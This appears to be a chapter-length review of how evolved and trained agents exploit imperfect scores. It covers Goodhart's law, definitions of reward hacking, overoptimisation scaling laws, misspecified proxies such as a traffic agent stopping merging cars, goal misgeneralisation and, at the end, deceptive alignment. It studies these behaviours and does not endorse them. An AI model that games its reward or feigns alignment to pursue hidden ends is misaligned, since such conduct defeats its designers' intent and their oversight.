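| Plan | Total episodes | Winner's measured lead | Winner's lead in skill |
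|---|---|---|---|
| 800 networks, 1 episode each | 800 | 450 | 225 |
| 160 networks, 5 episodes each | 800 | 290 | 245 |
| 27 networks, 30 episodes each | 810 | 205 | 195 |
| 800 networks once, then the top 10 for 30 more episodes each | 1,100 | 300 | 290 |
| 8,000 networks, 1 episode each | 8,000 | 535 | 270 |
| 800 networks, 30 episodes each | 24,000 | 325 | 310 |

Retesting the leaders is by far the most efficient option here. It takes 300 extra episodes and gets most of the benefit of testing every network 30 times, because it runs no extra episodes on networks that had little chance of winning. Such and colleagues chose the elite of each generation this way.

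Testing ten times as many networks raises the winner's skill a little, but half of its lead is still due to luck. A larger population is more useful in an evolution strategy, where lucky mutations pull the centre in random directions and their effects partly cancel out.

When the aim is to choose parents for the next generation rather than one final network, brief tests are usually enough. If the top 2 per cent become parents after one episode each, their average lead in skill is about 170 points, compared with about 240 after 30 episodes each. The longer test therefore produces about 1.4 times as much progress per generation, but a search using the shorter test can run for 30 generations with the episodes that the longer test uses in one. The search with shorter tests will usually get further, provided that mutation keeps supplying new variation. Longer tests become more worthwhile as the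 candidates become more alike, but the number of episodes needed also rises, since detecting a difference one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, tested this trade-off with CMA-ES on noisy mathematical functions and six other tasks, including CartPole. Their method starts with a short trial to check how much the ranking of candidates changes when they are measured again, and uses ordinary CMA-ES if the ranking is stable. Otherwise, it measures nearly every candidate once, estimates the probability that each belongs among the best, and weights its contribution to the update by that probability. A borderline candidate therefore counts in part, rather than fully or not at all.

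With the same total number of evaluations, this program won 86 per cent of all comparisons against a version of CMA-ES that tested every candidate ten times, and 44 out of 50 on CartPole. Against ordinary CMA-ES, which tests each candidate once, it won only 54 per cent of comparisons, and on CartPole it lost 30 times and won 19. Most of its advantage over repeated testing therefore seems to come from running more generations rather than from the more elaborate weighting.

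A search can tolerate a lot of luck if the experimenter measures the final network properly. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) points out that an agent's best training score is a biased estimate of its ability, and that removing the bias takes a second, independent evaluation. Such and colleagues did this by taking the highest-scoring elite from the whole of each run, playing 200 new episodes with it, and reporting the new average.

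### High scores in a game that never changes

Testing an agent on more episodes reduces the effect of luck on its score, unless every episode is the same. In Chrabaszcz and colleagues' experiment, one *Q\*bert* network trained with the Salimans algorithm scored exactly 12,775 points in all 30 test episodes. The standard deviation was zero, so under the formula, the whole score would count as skill. The identical scores could mean that the network coped perfectly with 30 different openings, or that the idle steps at the start made no difference to the game.

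A network that had memorised a sequence of button presses would also get the same score every time. Such a network is overfitted, meaning it fits the details of its training conditions so closely that it does badly when they change. Replaying the same game can reveal that a network was lucky, but detecting overfitting requires changing the game.

Machado and colleagues show how well an agent can score by memorisation, using an algorithm called the Brute, which is not a neural network and does not evolve. It records the sequences of actions it has tried, repeats the best one, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. An earlier study reported that in the original, deterministic emulator the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

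To detect such memorisation, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions, the rule Wilson and colleagues used, under which the emulator repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. A sequence that changes action ten times will have every change happen on time in only about 6 per cent of episodes, and one with 20 changes in about 0.3 per cent. An agent that watches the screen can correct for a late move. They compared the Brute with DQN on five games, of which these are three:

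| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute appears to be about twice as good as DQN at *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* without sticky actions, but does much worse than DQN at both games when they are added. Sticky actions can also make a game somewhat harder for ordinary agents. In tests with *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and an improved version called Rainbow, but Rainbow stayed ahead.

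Machado and colleagues consider the older test too weak. It adds random idle steps (often called no-ops) at the start of the game, but the game is still deterministic after that, so a method like the Brute still does well. In *Freeway*, the idle steps have no effect. They also don't rule out tricks that need exact timing. The *Q\*bert* network that found the platform bug still triggered it in about a quarter of its test episodes.

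Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, tried both kinds of test on two groups of evolved networks. One group had evolved in the unchanging emulator, and the other with a 0.5 per cent chance of a random action at each frame. Adding up to 499 idle steps at the start changed the first group's scores on every game except *Pitfall*, where they stayed at zero, but it also hurt the second group's scores a good deal. Randomly repeating actions ruined the first group's scores and had very little effect on the second group's. The second group scored lower in the unchanging game, so ranking the groups by their ordinary scores would have put the more fragile one first.

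Their result suggests that designers should vary the game during training as well as in the final test. If a seed determines the game's random events, the program can use a new seed for each generation. If all networks in a generation share that seed, they face the same events, so none gets an easier game than the others. Networks that succeeded only because of one series of events, whether by luck or by overfitting, then tend to drop out in the next generation.

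This works only if the program also retests the networks it keeps. Suppose, in the example above, it stores the winner's old score of 450, although the winner's true lead is 225. A better network with a true lead of 300 would need at least 150 points of luck to replace it, which happens about once in 15 attempts.

Changing the random seed may not change the map. A network evolved to drive on a single race track usually learns only that track, and evolved players of *Super Mario Bros.* have cleared easy levels but struggled on levels they had not seen. The direct way to test for this is to hold some levels back during training and use them only at the end. Training on more varied levels can help, but the order may matter. Risi and Togelius describe an experiment in which networks learned general driving skills when the program added a harder track each time the population had mastered the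 earlier ones, but not when it used all the tracks from the start.

Researchers can also overfit, by adjusting an algorithm until it does well on the games they report. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari emulator as a benchmark, recommends choosing the settings on a few training games and then testing once on the others. Such and colleagues chose the settings of their genetic algorithm on six of their thirteen games, so comparing those six with the other seven gives a rough check for overfitting. The algorithm beat the evolution strategy on two of the six and four of the seven, so there is no sign that its results depended on tuning to particular games.

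## When is a score safe to optimise?

If a score is the sum of skill and normally distributed luck, choosing a higher-scoring network never lowers the expected skill. The *NetHack* agents that stay on the early levels to kill monsters have a more serious problem than luck, because more training on points may bring them no closer to the amulet. Several groups of researchers have worked out conditions under which optimising a proxy helps, stops helping or does harm. Evolutionary search meets only some of their assumptions.

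### Extremal, causal and adversarial failures

Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect of luck regressional. In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, selection pushes the measure into a range where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. The relationship may have been a simplification that fitted only ordinary cases, or a different process may take over beyond some point. In *Q\*bert*, a score of up to about 24,000 usually reflects how far the agent got, but an agent that scores close to a million has found the platform bug after the first level. A designer who compared scores with progress in ordinary play would have found good agreement and no sign of the bug. *Embedded Agency* compares the extremal form to extrapolation and describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional form, because behaviour changes sharply.

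The causal form requires somebody to intervene in the system. In many Atari games good players survive longer, so episode length is a fair sign of skill. Suppose a designer notices this and gives every agent ten extra lives. Episodes get longer, but the agents play no better. Selecting the networks with the longest episodes would not be the causal form, because selection doesn't change the game. It could still end in an extremal failure, such as an agent that survives by hiding in a corner.

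The adversarial form involves a second party with its own goals. The organisers of the five-in-a-row tournament would have faced it if a student had known that rival programs crashed after very distant moves and had entered a program built to exploit this. The evolved network made the same moves but had no information about the tournament, so its case fits the extremal form better. Counting wins was a good test of play on boards of ordinary size but a bad one on enormous boards.

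The regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law require only selection pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant name evolutionary selection as an important case of such pressure, so both forms apply directly to evolved players.

### Rare but enormous errors

In the simplest mathematical model, the measure is M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. The effect of strong selection depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how often they produce extreme values. A heavy-tailed distribution produces huge values much more often than a bell curve, which has thin tails.

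*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors cause only a very weak Goodhart effect. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three regimes. In the benign regime, stricter selection keeps improving the goal. In the weak regime it becomes useless, and in the strong regime it makes the goal worse.

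Suppose that 10,000 networks each play one episode, and that skill and luck both have a standard deviation of 100 points. One network also triggers a bug worth a million points, which has nothing to do with its skill. The 100 networks with the highest scores are, on average, about 190 points more skilled than the average network. But the top scorer is the network that triggered the bug, and its expected skill is only average. Selecting only the top scorer instead of the top 100 therefore loses the whole expected gain in skill.

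In this example the error is independent of skill. In games it often isn't. For example, an agent has to finish the first level of *Q\*bert* before it can trigger the platform bug. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error have thin tails. They also construct an example in which only the error has heavy tails and over-optimisation occurs.

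These results apply to increasingly strict selection from one fixed distribution. Random search works this way, but evolution changes the distribution in every generation. If offspring inherit the bug-finding behaviour, an error that was rare in the first generation can be common a few generations later.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any change of policy could raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Let J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) be the average totals that a policy π earns under each reward. The pair of rewards is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

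J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Otherwise it is unhackable. The proxy may treat two policies as equal when the true reward does not, or the other way round.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot can switch from cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen to cleaning just the attic, which raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

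In the corridor game with the coin and the exit, let the true reward be 1 if the agent reaches the exit and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 30 steps, standing still earns 0 points, circling the coin earns 15 and leaving at once earns 20. The score is unhackable on this set of three policies because no switch between them raises the score and lowers the true reward. With a limit of 50 steps, circling earns 25 points, so switching from leaving to circling raises the score while the true reward falls from 1 to 0. The score becomes hackable once the limit exceeds 40 steps.

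Even the 30-step score is hackable if policies can involve chance. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof is simplest for policies that can make a random choice at the start of an episode and stick to it. It starts with one policy that is best under both rewards and another that is worst under both. Playing the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise gives every value in between as λ varies. For any third policy, one λ matches its proxy value and one matches its true value. If the two differ, a mixture with λ halfway between them beats the third policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if the two values of λ agree for every policy, and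 then both rewards rank all policies identically.

In the 30-step corridor, circling earns 15 of the 20 points available to the three policies, which matches the score of the mixture with λ = 0.75. But it never reaches the exit, which matches λ = 0. The mixture with λ = 0.375 leaves at once in 37.5 per cent of episodes and stands still in the rest, averaging 7.5 points. Switching from this mixture to circling doubles the score but reduces the chance of reaching the exit to zero.

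That mixture requires the agent to remember its random choice, but a policy without memory can show the same thing. Suppose a hesitant agent steps right with probability one third at every step and otherwise waits. It reaches the exit within 30 steps in about 57 per cent of episodes and averages 11.4 points, while circling scores higher but never reaches the exit. For policies without memory, Skalse and colleagues use a different proof, which relies on the total reward being a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Their result still holds if the set contains only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones.

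If the set of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, every reward has some unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the reward does. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the reward until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. At that point the two policies tie, which the definition of unhackability allows.

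An evolved network that always takes the action with the largest output is deterministic. If the network has no memory and the game has finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many such policies, so the more favourable theorem applies. That theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the printed score may not be one, as in the 50-step corridor. An evolution strategy that climbs a smoothed score is closer to the stochastic case, because it picks a random mutation for each episode, like the policy that makes one random choice at the start.

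Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict. It counts every possible change of policy, however unlikely, so a hackable proxy may never cause trouble. For example, a search in the 30-step corridor might move from hesitating to circling and then to leaving at once.

### Comparison with a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It uses a reference policy, such as one that the designer already trusts, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward in the situations that this policy visits. In the version given in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy:

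J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_ref).

Suppose the hesitant agent is the reference policy and the search covers deterministic networks that see only their current square. With 30 steps, the highest-scoring network leaves at once and reaches the exit every time, compared with 57 per cent of the time for the hesitant agent, so the score is not hackable. With 50 steps, the highest-scoring network circles the coin and never leaves, while the hesitant agent almost always reaches the exit, so the score is hackable.

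The hesitant agent never steps left, so all its points come from the exit. In the situations it visits, the points and the true reward are perfectly correlated. This does not make the 50-step score safe to optimise, because the agent never goes near the coin.

The definition concerns only the policy that maximises the proxy, which evolutionary search often fails to find. A proxy can meet the definition and still hinder the search. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that policy gradient training can stall near a bad output if that output earns more proxy reward than the current policy's average but less than the best output. In the 30-step corridor, circling the coin is such an output because it earns more than a beginner usually does but less than reaching the exit. The paper's theorem covers only policy gradients, but the *Seaquest* dive stalled evolution strategies in a similar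 way.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy further first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They generated many small environments, most of them grids, trees or random networks of states, and optimised proxies that blended the true reward with another random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 experiments. The rewards were random and the environments small, so mistakes made by human designers may follow another pattern.

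They explain the fall geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. Optimisation moves the point in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy.

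This can do harm. Suppose two numbers between 0 and 1 describe every policy in a racing game: x for how much of the track it drives and y for how many bonuses it collects. The score is x + 0.5y. The designer dislikes detours for bonuses, so the true reward is x − 0.5y.

| Stage | x | y | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The agent drives the whole track | 1 | 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.625 |
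| Highest score | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

At first, the agent drives more of the track and collects more bonuses, and the gain from driving outweighs the harm from the bonuses. Once it drives the whole track, it can raise its score only by collecting more bonuses, which lowers the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to decide when to stop training. The designer must supply an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the gain in proxy reward, divided by the distance the policy moves, drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. A move that gains so little for its distance runs nearly at right angles to the proxy, so a true reward within θ of the proxy could fall.

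In the racing game, the angle between the two rewards is about 53 degrees, and the threshold is about 0.89. On the first stretch, the score rises by 1.12 points per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so training continues. On the second stretch, it rises by only 0.5, so training stops at the corner, where the true reward is highest.

Early stopping can lose true reward, because it has to be safe for every true reward that θ allows. If the designer had liked bonuses, stopping at the corner would have lost 0.125 points. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented the fall in every case but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also allows for uncertainty about the true reward, by training against a set of proxies that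 correlate well enough with it.

Most evolved players don't follow the smooth path in this account. A deterministic policy is a corner of the solid, or occasionally another point on its surface, and a genetic algorithm jumps between such points. Karwowski and colleagues guarantee an initial improvement only if training starts inside the solid, at a policy that sometimes tries every action, and the angle is less than 90 degrees. However, the test behind their stopping rule works for any two policies, so a program could apply it to a parent and its offspring. The program would need to know θ and measure how often each network takes each action in each state. Chance variation between episodes would make the scores and these counts uncertain.

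Karwowski and colleagues also found slightly smaller falls for agents that discount later rewards more heavily. This agrees with the corridor, where circling beats leaving only if the episode is long enough. But differences in discounting explained less than 1 per cent of the variation.

### How much pressure does one generation apply?

Best-of-n selection draws n candidates from a fixed source and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied it to answers written by language models. A large model, called the gold model, replaced human judges, and smaller models trained to predict its preferences served as the proxies. As n grew, the gold model's score for the chosen answers rose and then fell.

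Gao and colleagues measure the pressure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which here shows how much selection has changed the distribution of answers. To calculate it, give each candidate a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy score. Before selection every percentile is equally likely. The best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n candidates can be the winner and the other n − 1 must all fall below u. KL is the average logarithm of this density over the winners. Since log u averages −1/n for them,

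KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested 798 mutated networks per generation. If they had kept only the best one, the selection pressure would have been log 798 − 797/798 = 6.68 − 1.00, or about 5.7 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Doubling the number of networks would add only about 0.7 nats. They combined the best 50 rather than keeping only one, which is weaker selection. The genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues chose parents with equal probability from the top 20 of about 1,000 networks, a pressure of roughly log 50, or 3.9 nats.

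With d = √KL, the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments follow the curve

R = d(α − βd).

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula after testing n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β. Normally distributed noise alone would never make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal form, in which selection finds answers unlike those the proxy model was trained on.

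Random search over networks is best-of-n selection, but the KL formula assumes that no two candidates tie, and many Atari networks score exactly zero. The formula applies to evolution only within a single generation. Mutation then creates networks that the original source would hardly ever have produced, so the formula can't give the total KL for a whole run. A designer also can't compare 5.7 nats with the peak for another training method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n selection for a similar gain, and they warn against using KL to compare methods.

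Their proxy was also a learned model, whereas an Atari game calculates its score by fixed rules. The learned copy of *Doom* is a closer match, and evolved controllers exploited its mistakes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the calculation. They assume that the candidates' true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With a limit of K nats and M comparisons between pairs of candidates, they prove that

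gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all candidates that are suitable for a given request. In a game where every network is suitable, p is 1.

If K is 5.7 nats, the first term limits the gain to about 3.4 standard deviations of skill. The best of 800 candidates averages about 3.2, so the limit is fairly tight. The second term applies when a person compares pairs of episodes instead of relying on a score. With fewer than about 150 comparisons, the number of comparisons would limit the gain more than the size of the generation does. Aouad and colleagues report that a curve of this form fits their language-model experiments well. Evolved networks meet the assumptions less well, since siblings share most of their weights and so much of their skill.

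### Sudden changes in more capable agents

A designer could notice the true reward levelling off smoothly and stop in time, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases with much less warning. They built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks and trained networks of different sizes on them. The tasks were controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, giving insulin and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. For five of the proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of these cases, the true reward fell abruptly as the agents changed their behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

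In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true aim was short journeys, but the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which briefly slowed the traffic. Larger networks stopped the cars before they merged, so the many vehicles already on the motorway kept moving fast. The average speed rose, but the average journey took longer because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

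The proxies for *Riverraid* did not become harmful as the networks grew. In one version, the proxy rewarded the agent for keeping its plane flying as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks did better on both, because planes that survive pass checkpoints and earn points. But some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level while the simulation continues, so they survived without flying anywhere. In the other version, the proxy put too little weight on smooth flying. Larger networks did no harm here either, but longer training improved both rewards at first and then became harmful.

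Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over 30 episodes for each policy they checked. The correlation was positive in most cases, even for agents that hacked their reward, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have missed the problem.

Pan and colleagues designed these proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary proxies fail. They also used gradient-based training. But in the traffic exploit, stopping the merging cars raises the average speed however the agent learns to do it, so an evolved network would also score higher if selection produced this behaviour.

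Greater capability can also make a proxy less harmful. In the 50-step corridor, a network whose inputs include the number of steps left scores highest by circling first and leaving late. Selecting for points therefore favours an agent that reaches the exit.

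## Does an evolved agent pursue the score?

The search used the score to select which networks to copy, so the score shaped the late leaver before its episode in the corridor began. The agent's behaviour fits the description that it wants points and is saving the exit for last, but the finished network may not itself pursue the score. Whether it does affects what the agent will do in a game unlike the one it evolved in.

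### The search and the network

Only the search program compares scores and changes weights. The network usually keeps the same weights while it plays, and it often doesn't receive the score as an input.

Suppose evolution under the 30-step limit has produced a network that walks to the exit, and its only input is the number of its current square. Someone then makes the exit worthless and raises the coin's value to 1,000 points. The network still walks to the exit, because its input has not changed. If the search continued with the new values, other networks that circle the coin would eventually replace it.

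Some networks receive the score. Many Atari games show it on the screen, so a network that receives all the pixels also receives the score, whether or not it uses it. The networks that were supposed to tell food from poison received their rewards during the test, and some of the best ones used each reward only as a sign of what would come next.

### Adaptations in animals

Biologists similarly distinguish executing adaptations from maximising fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped earlier generations to reproduce, and an animal can act on it without any idea of reproduction. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe hungry rats that would rather explore unfamiliar places than eat, and monkeys that press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. The researchers think evolution probably built in such motives because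 exploring helped animals to reproduce.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues extend the comparison to people in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Plants follow rules of thumb that natural selection has picked out. People also make plans, sometimes for things that selection would not favour, such as having no children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an evocative analogy and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. By this analogy, the *Kung-Fu Master* program that keeps repeating a crouching punch is much more like a plant than a person.

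### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The training program is one such system, which they call the base optimiser. Its criterion is the base objective, which for an evolved player is the fitness function. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion for that search is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good results during training, not one that a programmer wrote.

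"Risks from Learned Optimization" also defines a behavioural objective, which is the objective an observer would infer from what a system does. Even a bottle cap has one in a trivial sense, because it keeps water in the bottle, but the person who designed it did the optimising. A high score therefore cannot show that a network is an optimiser, because that depends on the algorithm the network runs.

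The base objective for the checkers program Blondie24 was tournament points. During a game, the complete program searches for the move that the evolved network's ratings favour. This makes it an optimiser, but it maximises those ratings and contains no record of the points. It is not a mesa-optimiser, because people wrote the search by hand and evolution produced only the ratings. In a mesa-optimiser, training also produces the search.

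### Evolved evaluation networks

If an agent has a separate part for judging its own situation, researchers can compare those judgements with fitness. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, evolved agents with an action network that chose what to do and an evaluation network that rated the results. Evolution set the starting weights of both networks. During an agent's life, learning used the ratings to adjust only the action network. Populations that combined learning with evolution did better than those with only one.

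The evaluation network had an easy job, because its inputs included the agent's health and energy, which determined whether the agent died or reproduced. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, removed this help. Their worlds had just 16 numbered states and four actions, and each state added 1 to the agent's fitness, subtracted 1 or left it unchanged. The evaluation network received only the number of the state, as four binary digits. In the world where learning helped most, the ratings of agents with this two-network design had a correlation of just over 0.7 with fitness after 200 generations. These are the ratings of one such agent:

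| States | Effect on fitness | Evolved rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | +1 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| 2, 10, 14 | 0 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 1, 5, 9, 13 | −1 | 0.00 to 0.26 |

The network rates even-numbered states highly and odd-numbered states poorly, except for state 6. This is a very simple proxy for fitness, since the last binary digit shows whether a number is even or odd. It works well in this world because all the beneficial states are even and all the harmful ones are odd. If states 2, 10 and 14 became harmful, the agent would train itself to visit them.

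Batali and Grundy argue that the errors are useful. From state 12 the agent can't reach any state that adds to its fitness, and two of its four actions lead to state 13, where it loses a point. The inflated rating of state 14 trains the agent to go there instead. With 500 rounds of learning per lifetime, populations of such agents reached an average fitness of 0.63 in this world, compared with 0.44 for populations that could not learn.

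Another of their designs predicts the result of each action and picks the action with the highest-rated prediction. In state 1, one of these agents predicts that an action will lead to state 8, which it rates highly. The action actually leads to state 4, which adds a point to the agent's fitness. The prediction is wrong and the ratings are inaccurate (state 4 is rated near zero), but together they produce a good move. Selection acted only on the result, so neither the predictions nor the ratings had to be accurate on their own.

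Batali and Grundy also evolved agents that could not inherit good behaviour. Each newborn started with random weights in the network that chose its actions, so it could improve only by learning from its evaluation network. In one design, evolution then produced evaluation networks whose ratings matched fitness more closely than when agents inherited their behaviour.

### When the best reward is not fitness

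*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) found that even the best available reward can differ from fitness, so inaccurate ratings do not necessarily mean that evolution is unfinished. The paper's agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness went up by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. It learned by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action from experience.

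Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best gave a hungry agent −0.01 per step if it was not thirsty and −0.05 if it was. All the reward functions that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. A few rewarded not being thirsty so strongly that agents drank far more often but had low fitness.

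Thirst matters in the reward because the agent is a limited learner. If the reward depends only on hunger, the agent can't find out that drinking was useful until it later eats. A small penalty for thirst gives it that information sooner. In principle, Q-learning finds the best policy for any reward, but a lifetime may be too short. These agents did not evolve. The researchers found the reward by exhaustive search, but evolution would also favour a reward that made limited learners fitter.

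Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, instead wrote a reward that agrees with fitness by construction. They argue that evolution in nature only slowly brings an animal's internal rewards into line with fitness, which itself changes as other animals evolve. In a simulation, the programmer can supply the reward directly. Their reward, EvER, favours the survival and reproduction of an agent's genes, including those of relatives, weighted by how many genes they share with the agent. Agents trained with it outperformed those from a leading evolutionary algorithm in two simple environments. The researchers don't claim that EvER is the best possible reward for learning, and the thirst penalty shows why a reward that agrees with fitness may not be the best.

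A reward can also change over the generations. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) simulates creatures that inherit reward values from their mothers, who have adjusted those values based on their own experience. The population gave up a behaviour that its rewards had at first encouraged but that turned out to be harmful.

### Coins, cheese and keys

An agent trained on a reward that exactly matches the designer's intention may still pursue a different goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, after training in which the wrong and right goals coincided. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in several small games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but they trained their agents by gradient-based reinforcement learning, not by evolution.

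In *CoinRun*, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agents scored badly even by the reward they were trained on, so this was not reward hacking.

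Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level would later collect them anywhere. Random placement helped less in a maze, where an agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues retrained it with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

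In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of the counted cases. Seeking yellow things and seeking lines would have earned the same reward in training, so choosing the gem was a mistake only relative to what the designer intended.

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this habit was easier to learn partly because keys turned up more often than rewards. As a proxy, keys resemble water in the hunger experiment, since both are useful only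 for getting something else, but the agent was never rewarded for collecting keys.

Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation does not require mesa-optimisation, and they do not claim to have found any. The *CoinRun* agent may plan a route to the end of the level, or it may have a large set of reactions that get it there.

### Does reward become the goal?

One view is that an agent's goal cannot be determined from its behaviour alone. Bailey lists several difficulties with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward from its actions. Several rewards may explain the same actions, the agent may act on features the observer has missed, and its mistakes may look like preferences. In the training levels of *CoinRun*, running to the right and running to the coin were the same behaviour, so more footage from those levels would not have shown which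 one the agent was pursuing.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's habits but need not become its goal. Training strengthens whatever led to reward, which may be a reaction to a wall or a preference for yellow. This view fits evolved networks especially well, because selection copies networks based on their behaviour, regardless of what caused it. A network with no information about the score, like the one in the corridor, can't be pursuing the score in any ordinary sense.

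Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This hypothesis and Turner's position are partly about different things, although they sound like opposites. One example in the paper is a squirrel that acts to get as much food as possible. For natural selection, food is only a proxy for offspring, so the squirrel maximises an internal reward without adopting the criterion that selected its ancestors.

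A better argument is that capable learners will come to represent the objective itself. Habits fail when the game varies, so more varied training gives a greater advantage to a network that keeps track of what earns points. The results with randomly placed coins in *CoinRun* support this, and so do Batali and Grundy's agents, whose ratings became more accurate when they could not inherit good actions. But the *CoinRun* agents may have learned only to follow coins, since coins and points always went together in their training. A language-model agent that reasons about its grader is much more likely to represent the score than a network that receives four binary digits.

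An agent can also represent the objective without having it as a goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser models the base objective and pursues it only as a means to some other end. It would score well in training because it modelled the objective, but would stop pursuing it once doing so no longer served that end.

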